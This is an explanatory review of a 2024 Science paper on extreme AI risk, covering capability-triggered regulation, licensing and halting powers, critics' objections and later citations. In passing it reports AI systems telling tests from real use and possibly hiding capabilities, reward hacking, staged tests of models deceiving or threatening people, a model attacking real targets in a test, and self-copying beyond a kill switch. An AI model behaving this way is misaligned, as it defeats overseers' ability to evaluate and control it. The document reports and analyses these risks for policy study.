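With a perfect trigger, both legislators prefer the third policy, even though they disagree about the future. If the test misses the milestone half the time, the average loss from reaching it is 55, midway between 10 and 100. The worried legislator then expects a loss of 44 and prefers strict rules now, while the sceptic still prefers the trigger. The compromise therefore depends on measuring the milestone well. It also doesn't resolve disagreements between people who agree about the timing but not about whether the milestone is dangerous.

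Companies' policies show how hard it is to define a threshold. For biological weapons, OpenAI's threshold depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, while Meta's depends on what the model would "uniquely enable". If a rival had already released an equally helpful model, a new one could cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Meta's. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to set measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but lets them choose the tiers.

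Even with an agreed definition, people can disagree about whether a model has met it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it "plausible" that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could not be more definite, even with extensive inside information. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous report. A legal trigger would need someone with the authority to settle such disputes, so it could never be fully automatic.

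Legislators have so far based their thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is easy to count. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class above 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. As algorithms improve, this number becomes a weaker guide to what a model can do. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, as the Science paper estimates, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 6.4 × 10²⁴, which is below both limits. The European Commission could still place such a model in the strictest class, but that again requires a judgement.

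American banking law already has automatic triggers like those the paper calls for, though the paper names no existing example. Since the early 1990s, regulators have had to impose specific restrictions on a bank as its capital falls below set levels. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the system had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's capital tends to fall only after it is already in trouble. AI tests could also trigger restrictions late if developers run them months after a model gains an ability.

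Politicians can also change a rule before it takes effect. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those duties depended on a date, but a legislature could also raise a capability threshold just as a model approached it. The postponed duties include human oversight of AI in uses such as hiring and law enforcement, the closest EU law comes to the paper's proposal to restrict AI's autonomy in key roles.

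### Licences and the power to halt

Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities. Drug companies and nuclear operators already need permission before they sell a medicine or run a reactor. An AI licence would apply earlier than a drug approval because it would cover development as well as release. A model could escape, or someone could steal it, before the company offered it to customers.

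A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that the public has downloaded. A national licence also binds only companies that the country's law can reach, which is one reason the paper calls for regulators that can support international agreements.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and that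 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The United States has therefore exercised a power much like the one in the paper. However, the paper proposed requirements tied to known levels of capability, and the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*. As a result, a developer cannot tell in advance what would lead to a refusal, and the public cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally.

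Three bills in Congress would put the power to block a dangerous model into law. Hashim and colleagues compare them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required for each advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
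| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |
| Formal Republican backing | None | None | One sponsor |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill, which two Republicans promoted as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised version, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two bills.

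The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to the Science paper, though the similarity doesn't show that the paper influenced it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the Act on 19 November, and it is still a discussion draft. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research.

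A narrower proposal, a bill described in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The switch would work only on copies the developer still controlled, so it would offer little protection against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

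Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If so, the bill would move away from the paper's proposal on this point, though Anthropic already practises several of the paper's other measures voluntarily.

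The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. At the growth rates in the Science paper, the effective computation for the largest training run would increase about 34-fold in that time.

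## What critics objected to and what they were answered

Few critics replied to the Science paper itself. In most of the relevant objections, critics were disputing its authors' wider campaign or the idea of catastrophic AI risk in general. Those objections count against the paper only where it makes the claim the critics disputed.

The direct replies to critics offer little argument. Supantha Mukherjee, who covered the preprint for Reuters in October 2023, wrote that some companies had objected to high compliance costs and disproportionate liability, but named none of them. Russell called the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said, "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." The University of Oxford press release used the same words seven months later. The comparison doesn't show whether a licence for frontier AI would be worth its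 cost.

Readers on forums that follow AI safety mostly approved of the paper. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* recommended the Science version as one of the best standalone introductions to the risks. One reader of the preprint's forum copy warned that denying governments and armies AI tools for manipulation would invite retaliation against safety researchers, but the preprint had not proposed denying them those tools.

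The campaign drew much more criticism than the paper. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collected academics' responses to the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, published five months before the preprint. A week after the preprint, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly with Hinton and Bengio. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* mentions the preprint, but neither critic was responding to it. Ng was attacking large technology companies, and LeCun, according to DailyAI, was responding to physicist Max Tegmark.

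The most developed criticism came later and was general rather than a reply to the paper. For example, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* rejects several of the paper's proposals.

### Present harms

Before the preprint appeared, critics had already accused the campaign of distracting from present harms. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the roboticist Noel Sharkey pointed to systems used in policing and job interviews that researchers had shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced, and said looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute added that describing AI itself as the danger shifts blame away from the people and organisations that build it. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

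Another version of the objection concerns geography. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that misinformation would do much more damage in the global South, and asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries rank extinction first. The objection applies fairly directly to the Science paper, since none of its authors gave an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India.

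Aitken's point about blame applies less well to this paper, because its proposals would hold people accountable for what they build by making developers carry the burden of proof and pay for foreseeable harm. Bengio and colleagues answered the objection about distraction in their own version of the paper, writing that this is "not a question of either/or" because present and future risks often share mechanisms and solutions.

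Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about AI catastrophe makes people care less about immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed some people five headlines about AI catastrophe, others five about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

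One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. The experiments are therefore evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to public opinion, but they did not measure effects on budgets or parliamentary time.

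Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction objection into steps. It holds that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies shift that debate towards future risks, and turns legislators' attention there too. They found little evidence for any of these steps. ChatGPT, for instance, is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. They concede that some distraction is possible, since a regulator worried about bias might pay for cleaner training data that would do nothing about loss of control. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

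They cited the California governor's 2024 veto of a bill on catastrophic risk as a sign that politicians were not neglecting current harms, but that evidence is weaker now because the same governor signed SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risk, in 2025. They also noted that a law that imposed burdens only once AI reached certain future capabilities could, in theory, distract from current harms. The Science paper's central proposal is a capability trigger of this kind.

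Britain's AI institute is a harder test because its staff and remit are limited. Rishi Sunak founded it in 2023 to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 the UK government renamed it and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

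The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replied to UK Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that others were dealing with those matters and that the institute's work did not centre on them. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, so the government did not focus it only on future risks. But the government did choose to drop bias from the work of the institute with the most technical expertise.

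Shared solutions reduce this competition but don't end it. Suppose full programmes on present harms and extreme risks would each need 70 units of funding, and 30 of each would pay for the same things, such as incident reporting and technical staff. Together they would cost 110 instead of 140, so a government with 100 to spend would still have to cut something. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) supports the idea of overlap by arguing that harms from existing AI can worsen other existential risks, but it doesn't estimate how likely or how large this effect is.

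Bias and privacy research may have been better funded than alignment research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Microsoft alone had over 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness, compared with about 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined. The figure of 125 is a rough extrapolation from 2022. The group also estimates that papers on subjects such as bias outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major conferences. That ratio can hold only if misalignment research is defined narrowly, because safety papers, not counting fairness, made up 8.3 percent of all papers at the leading conferences by 2026.

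How much money and attention each problem gets is a factual question. The reply "not either/or" doesn't address the question of value, which is whether a person whom an algorithm unfairly refuses a job today should have to wait while others try to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

### Market power and open models

VentureBeat reports that Ng's "greatest fear" was that exaggerated risks would help lobbyists win rules that "suppress open-source and crush innovation". LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture their regulators. If they succeeded, he said, "a small number of companies will control AI", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Bengio's answer, in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), addressed the danger but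 did not respond to the concern about market control.

This objection fits the Science paper poorly as an accusation about motives. The preprint listed no company affiliations, and LeCun's own employer had a commercial interest in open models. But a rule can entrench large companies whatever its supporters intend. If a licence cost a hypothetical $20 million a year in audits and staff, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 40 percent for one with $50 million. A licence that required a company to be able to withdraw its model would also, in practice, forbid open release, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

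The paper answers this objection by exempting small models and low-risk research, so the strict rules apply only to systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. With the threshold that high, the exemption answers most of the objection, because start-ups that cannot afford such a computer lose little under the rules. In the University of Oxford press release, Hutter also wanted to keep "a low barrier to entry" for research on less capable open-source systems.

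However, the exemption gets weaker with time because the paper uses two tests for which systems deserve strict rules: being among the most powerful in the world and reaching a dangerous capability. At the paper's growth rates, the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls 3.5-fold a year (1.4 × 2.5). A capability that costs $1 billion to reach now would cost about $82 million in two years and $23 million in three. Strict rules that apply to any system with the capability will therefore reach small companies and open models, while rules that cover only the most powerful systems will leave the dangerous capability unregulated once it is cheap.

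The AI Futures Project expects corporate AI to become dangerous "long before" open-source AI does, which would let governments exempt open models from licensing and concentrate on the large companies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they estimate that open-weight models are at most a few months behind corporate ones. If so, the exemption would soon cover models as capable as those that had needed a licence. They conclude that licensing can provide only a short delay, and that governments would have to keep tightening it, perhaps to the point of controlling which research people may publish.

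Critics also cite a precedent from the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

*AI as Normal Technology*, the earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that concentration is itself a safety problem. When many services depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the model's developer would have the access needed to find the flaw. The essay favours placing defences at the points attackers target. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check for suspicious patterns whether a person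 or a model wrote the message.

These critics prefer to regulate the uses of AI, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that such rules can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so, because they can apply to anyone who uses AI. A hospital or a small business might then carry the burden that the Science paper would place on a handful of developers.

### Waiting for evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act now on measures that help whether or not AI becomes extremely powerful, and to avoid restrictions that make sense only if it does. They therefore agree with much of the Science paper.

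| Measure in the Science paper | Narayanan and Kapoor's view |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection and incident reporting | Support |
| More technical expertise in government | Support |
| Outside audits | Support |
| More money for research on risks | Support, with more work on how people actually use and misuse AI |
| Liability | Useful but limited, because causes are hard to prove and it may deter development |
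| Monitoring of supercomputers | Less practical as training gets cheaper |
| Licences | Oppose |

Their case against licences starts from what they call a speculative risk, one where nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the doubt. They count catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war. They add that estimates of AI risk vary by orders of magnitude and rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. If so, nobody can prove Bengio and colleagues' claim that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh" those of preparing too early.

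They combine this with the principle that a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence would restrict people, unlike paying for better defences.

The AI Futures Project rejects the category of speculative risk, arguing that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 percent and a quarter were above 40 percent. No one has a precise model of how AI will erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take that danger seriously. The group compares Narayanan and Kapoor's position to that of people who, in early March 2020, thought a global Covid epidemic too speculative to prepare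 for.

The objection to the category seems right, because if uncertainty about models and probabilities disqualifies one risk, it also disqualifies several that Narayanan and Kapoor care about. The Covid comparison is weaker, because by March 2020 doctors had patients and epidemiologists had case counts, whereas nobody has observed the early cases of an AI takeover. The group admits that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war but calls this a difference of degree. Its reply also does little to refute the principle about freedom. The group fairly asks whether rules against entrenched bias would pass the same test, but that question doesn't justify licences.

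Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues take a related position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), arguing that evidence should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Narayanan and Dawn Song both co-wrote *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites that article. Song also co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper, so it is evidently possible to ask for both evidence and precautions.

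The closest thing to a reply from the Science paper's own side is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), since Krueger co-wrote both papers. They value evidence but warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if the standard of evidence is too high. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. In AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a heavy investor in the industry, has published *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to help uncover evidence, through measures such as reporting duties and access for outside researchers.

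That is a good answer to anyone who would wait for evidence before acting, because companies hold much of that evidence and can keep it from the public, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study showed. But it is not an argument for licences. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies", so the two sides mostly agree on this point.

They still disagree about whether a warning would come in time. Suppose precautions mean a loss of 10 units, a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and there is a 20 percent chance that AI is heading for one. Acting now loses 10. If a clear warning would come early enough 90 percent of the time, waiting loses only 3.8 on average (2 from catastrophes without a timely warning and 1.8 from precautions taken later). If the warning would come in time only 30 percent of the time, waiting loses 14.6, so acting now is better. These numbers are invented,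 and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using any. But they expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to notice trouble and respond, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thinks people may get only one attempt at handling the biggest risk. Evidence on how fast AI improves bears directly on this factual disagreement.

### Too weak for the danger

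Other critics think the paper's proposals are too weak. To them, if extinction is possible and developers do not know how to make advanced systems safe, it seems odd to let developers keep building them until a test finds something worrying, especially when the authors themselves think tests can miss dangers.

Barnett and Scher draw the stronger conclusion, in a general argument that is not a reply to the paper. They favour building the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, leading to an internationally coordinated halt. The Science paper devotes less than a sentence to the details of international agreements. McIlraith went further in the University of Oxford press release, saying that countries must agree to restrict the development and use of AI and to share information to check compliance, as they have with nuclear weapons.

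The paper's scope was partly deliberate. The co-author JanB described the preprint as the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do "aside from pausing AI". The group would probably have lost some of its more optimistic members, such as Abbeel, if the paper had called for a pause.

The measures are also stricter than they look, because developers would have to show that their systems are safe enough. The paper leaves the limit on risk to governments. A regulator that set a very low limit could refuse every frontier system, in effect imposing a moratorium, since even Anthropic's long risk report did not, in METR's view, rule out dangerous misalignment. If the limit were high, almost any system would pass and the review would be a formality.

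Kapoor and Narayanan object to stronger measures on practical grounds. They argue that nuclear controls worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while the methods for building AI are widely known. The comparison is somewhat incomplete, since frontier training also needs large numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. But cheaper training would weaken chip controls over time, and an agreement would have to last as long as the danger did.

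Much of the dispute is about how likely catastrophe is, although people who accept the same facts can still disagree about how much risk a society should run for the benefits of AI. Anyone who shared Barnett and Scher's view that losing control of AI would probably cause human extinction would find the paper timid, while most readers who put the chance far lower would find a worldwide halt absurd.

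### Whether events changed minds

Kapoor and Narayanan have mostly kept their position. In 2026 they still rejected what they call extraordinary intervention, meaning precautionary limits on companies that have not caused the harm, especially when a government bypasses normal lawmaking. But they accepted that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". They also wrote that they did not expect a smooth transition by default, and listed schools, hospitals and power grids among poorly defended targets.

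Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, whom they had partly persuaded. Thompson agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly, like an ordinary technology, but thought its cyber and biological risks unusual enough to justify keeping some products off the market. A person's forecast is evidently a poor guide to the policy they will support. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the comparison with past technologies but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because a country facing such a technology can't risk slowing its own defences.

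In *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*, Ng promised to keep an open mind and consult people who feared extinction, but in October 2023 he was still calling the risk overhyped. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did change his mind. In 2016 he asked whether people wouldn't simply notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. By 2023, Swoboda and colleagues report, he regarded AI as an existential risk, though because of malicious users and not because AI might escape control.

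Events in mid-2026 gave both sides some support. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system that followed its instructions too literally would fail early tests, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Claude Mythos 5 did fail a test, but one in which it could reach real targets. People then stopped its attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences outside the model to do.

The critics also feared unilateral action by the executive. Their 2026 essay warns against it and mentions rumours of licensing. The US government's conduct that June supported this fear, as it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without needing a new law.

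## How policy documents and later papers have cited it

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" has 232 citations in Scopus, a database run by the publisher Elsevier, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's page for the paper. The count is undated and has probably grown. Even if it dates from early December 2026, the paper has averaged more than seven citations a month since May 2024.

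Scopus counts citations only from the journals, books and conference proceedings it covers. It leaves out most government reports and also preprints, where much AI research appears first and sometimes exclusively. Google Scholar searches more widely, so it usually gives higher figures, but it also counts duplicates and student work. Both databases count citations that criticize the paper the same as those that rely on it.

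The paper's two versions also complicate the count. Some works cite the 2023 preprint and others cite the *Science* article, and a database may treat the two versions as one work or two. Adding the two totals would double-count works that cite both. For instance, if 120 works cited the preprint, 232 cited the article, and 20 of these cited both, the sum would be 352, although only 332 works had cited either version.

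It can also be hard to tell which version a writer had read. Bengio and colleagues posted their own version of the *Science* text on the preprint server arXiv, under the same entry as the 2023 preprint. Anyone who follows an old reference to that entry now sees the 2024 text unless they select an earlier version. They could wrongly assume that a writer in 2023 knew of the demand for safety cases and the automatic triggers.

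### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest example of a government-backed document that cites the paper. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit to summarise the science on advanced AI, and it has appeared in three editions. Independent experts write it and take comments from a panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations. The experts do not recommend specific policies, so the report could not endorse the paper's proposals for licences or a one-third share for safety research, even if every contributor favoured them.

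Several people worked on both the report and the Science paper.

| Edition | Contributing experts | Co-authors of the Science paper among them |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | Bengio (chair), Mindermann (scientific lead), Russell, Song, Yao, Zhang |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | The same six, and Hinton |
| Second edition, February 2026 | More than 100 | Bengio (chair), Mindermann (adviser to the chair), Hinton, Russell, Yao, Zhang |

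As chair, Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, so his role matters more than the small share of names suggests. But Narayanan and Kapoor, critics who oppose the licences that the Science paper proposes, also took part. Narayanan was a senior adviser on all three editions, and Kapoor joined the writing group for the second and third.

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, came out in the same month as the Science paper and cites the preprint. Its section on loss of control does so three times:

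- for the view of some researchers that advanced AI agents could arrive sooner than people used to think;
- for scenarios in which such agents cause catastrophic harm, especially if people stand in their way;
- for the observation that "some leading researchers" have emphasised scenarios of this kind.

Those leading researchers include the report's own chair and scientific lead, which a reader would learn only by looking up the reference. Still, Bengio's interim report made little use of their authority. It called the scenarios hypothetical and their likelihood "highly contentious", and added that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. It also said that better training and oversight had made some of the newer, more capable systems easier to control, a reason for optimism that the Science paper does not give.

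By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* had switched to citing the *Science* version. Its section on loss of control cites the paper for the argument that a severe loss of control could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, much as human control of the environment has threatened other species. The paper makes the first half of this argument in nearly the same words, but not the comparison with other species. It cites no source for its claim about extinction, so the reference leads readers to the same claim without further evidence.

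The second citation in that section is less flattering. The report lists the Science paper as one of four works that describe how loss of control might lead to catastrophe, and says such accounts exist only "in broad strokes". That fairly describes the last step of the paper's argument, and is a notable concession because Bengio chaired the report.

Both editions probably also cite the paper earlier, in their chapters on AI's capabilities. They number their references in order of first appearance, and in each list the paper appears next to works by LeCun and the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Judea Pearl, all of whom have argued that current methods lack something important. The chapters probably cite the paper to represent one side of the dispute over how far those methods can go.

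### How independent the report is

The section on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* cites 58 works not cited earlier in the report. Thirteen of them, or 22 percent, are also among the 95 references in the Science paper, and four of those thirteen share at least one author with the paper. When the report and the paper agree, they are therefore partly drawing on the same studies, which some of the same people chose.

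Both texts cite a 1989 article by Peter Denning about the first major internet worm, but they draw different conclusions from it. Bengio and colleagues use it to show that controlling software is "an old and unsolved problem". The report cites it for reassurance, since malicious programs have long spread almost irreversibly and the internet has not collapsed. Both readings are reasonable. The worm shows that people can lose control of software without disaster, but it was a simple program that could not plan around the people trying to remove it.

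The report is also more cautious about the mathematics of power-seeking. The Science paper cites the theorem by Turner and colleagues without qualification. The report explains the theorem and then warns that such results "do not directly imply" that AI systems will undermine human control in practice. It points out that some of the key models assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalising from training is equally likely.

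The report's description of one source, though, became less careful over time. All the 2024 and 2025 editions cite the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from 2023. The interim edition noted that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control. The January 2025 edition dropped that caveat and presented loss of control as one of the concerns that led people to sign. This was true of some signatories, including Bengio, but the statement itself gives no reasons.

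The largest difference is over what to do under uncertainty. The Science paper holds that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. The *International AI Safety Report* agrees that waiting for clear evidence might leave too little time, at least if AI advances very quickly and learns to hide bad intentions. But it also tells policymakers to consider the downsides of each form of preparation and the possibility that the danger never appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" and adds that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures.

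Bengio thus led both the Science paper, which answers the question, and the report, which leaves it open. This difference does not mean that he changed his mind, because the report had to be acceptable to many people who disagree with him. Citing the report as official confirmation of the paper would therefore be a mistake. The report confirms that prominent researchers fear a loss of control and that the possibility deserves study, but it does not endorse their judgement about how urgently governments should act.

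### What the 2026 edition adds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered. The writers explain that other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel, deal with the broader questions. Readers who think that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms could still object to the narrower scope.

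The 2026 edition also has better evidence on two of the paper's warnings. One is that an AI system might behave well only because people are testing it. The 2025 edition compared this to a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only when its owner is home, and found little evidence of how likely such behaviour was in AI. The 2026 edition lists models' more frequent ability to tell tests from real use among the year's main developments, and concludes that developers might miss dangerous capabilities before release as a result. Recognising a test removes one obstacle to hiding a bad goal, but it doesn't show that a model is hiding one.

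The other warning is that people may hand over control to AI systems. The 2025 edition of the report noted that researchers had barely studied this possibility. The 2026 edition describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. In another study, clinicians became worse at finding tumours on their own after a few months of working with AI support.

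Bengio and colleagues feared that organisations would cut back on human checks to save money. The experiment suggests that an organisation could keep its human reviewers and still lose much of the benefit, because the reviewers may accept whatever the AI proposes. A law requiring human oversight would then have to specify more than a person's presence. However, the participants were labelling data, and someone approving a military strike might take more care.

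### Citations in research papers

In their research agenda on avoiding extinction, Barnett and Scher cite the paper mainly as an authority on loss of control. It is the first of the five works they recommend, probably because of alphabetical order rather than importance. The list is alphabetical by author except for Barnett's own work, which comes last.

Citing the Science paper may still have helped the agenda because of the paper's standing. The agenda is aimed partly at people who work on American national security, and a sceptical official would probably take an article in *Science* more seriously than a forum post. Three of the five works are posts on blogs or forums. The other two are the Science paper and a conference paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (Mindermann also co-wrote the Science paper).

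*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the paper very differently. It collects 26 anecdotes, from the work of more than 100 researchers, about AI systems that found surprising solutions. Some were discoveries, such as a move in the board game Go that experts first took for a mistake, and others were exploits, in which a system earned its reward without doing what its developers wanted.

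One collection of examples in which rewards fail to capture what developers intend cites the Science paper only when explaining what it left out. The omitted cases are mostly tests that researchers had staged to see whether a model would deceive or threaten someone, and the citation follows a statement that such cases matter for "broader AI safety discussions". The Science paper also claims that rewards usually fail to capture developers' intentions, but the collection's introduction credits that point to older technical work.

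This is a background citation, and Dharna and colleagues' argument would be just as strong without it. Technical researchers have better sources than a four-page policy article for how AI systems go wrong, since the article took those findings from elsewhere. The citation suggests that the article is more useful to them as a short way of saying that the subject matters outside the laboratory. Clune co-wrote both papers, so familiarity may also have influenced the choice.

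The following table compares the four works.

| Citing work | Version cited | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Preprint | Some leading researchers think dangerous AI agents could come soon and cause a catastrophe |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | *Science* | Loss of control could end in extinction, though accounts of how remain sketchy |
| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | *Science* | Further reading on loss of control |
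| Dharna and colleagues, August 2026 | *Science* | Staged tests of misbehaviour matter for AI safety |

Three of the four cite the paper mainly to support the claim that an extreme risk exists, and the fourth cites it as background. None of the passages described here uses it as the source of a particular measure, although research and policy proposals take up more than half of the paper. The remark about "broad strokes" is the closest any of them comes to criticism.

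The pattern may not hold more widely, because these four works are not a random sample. Two are editions of the same report, and all except Barnett and Scher's agenda had a co-author of the Science paper among their writers or leaders. Specialists in law and regulation might cite the proposals much more often. Scopus probably leaves the two editions and the agenda out of its count of 232, because none of them is a journal article, book or conference paper.

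### Influence that citation counts miss

Some of the paper's influence may now be indirect, through the International AI Safety Report, which cites it on loss of control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with other researchers, refers readers to the report for a survey of AI's benefits and risks. Citation databases record that reference only as a citation of the report, so they don't capture the indirect link to the Science paper.

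Tracing these references back also shows that the claim that experts fear extinction has few independent sources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* supports it with the *Statement on AI Risk* and the survey by Grace and colleagues. Barnett and Scher, the interim report, the January 2025 edition and the Science paper also cite the statement. All five documents therefore rely on a single sentence that Bengio and Hinton signed, so they confirm one another less than they seem to. The survey is better evidence because it covered thousands of researchers, most of whom were not involved in the statement.

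Laws and diplomatic declarations, such as the texts of the AI Seoul Summit, seldom list sources, so it is hard to tell whether their drafters had read the paper. They could have read it without citing it, and any similar ideas could have come from elsewhere, because many of the paper's ideas were already in circulation.

### Where the if-then commitments came from

The history of if-then commitments shows how much of the paper was new. Such a commitment needs a list of dangerous abilities, a way to test for them, and a company willing to commit in advance.

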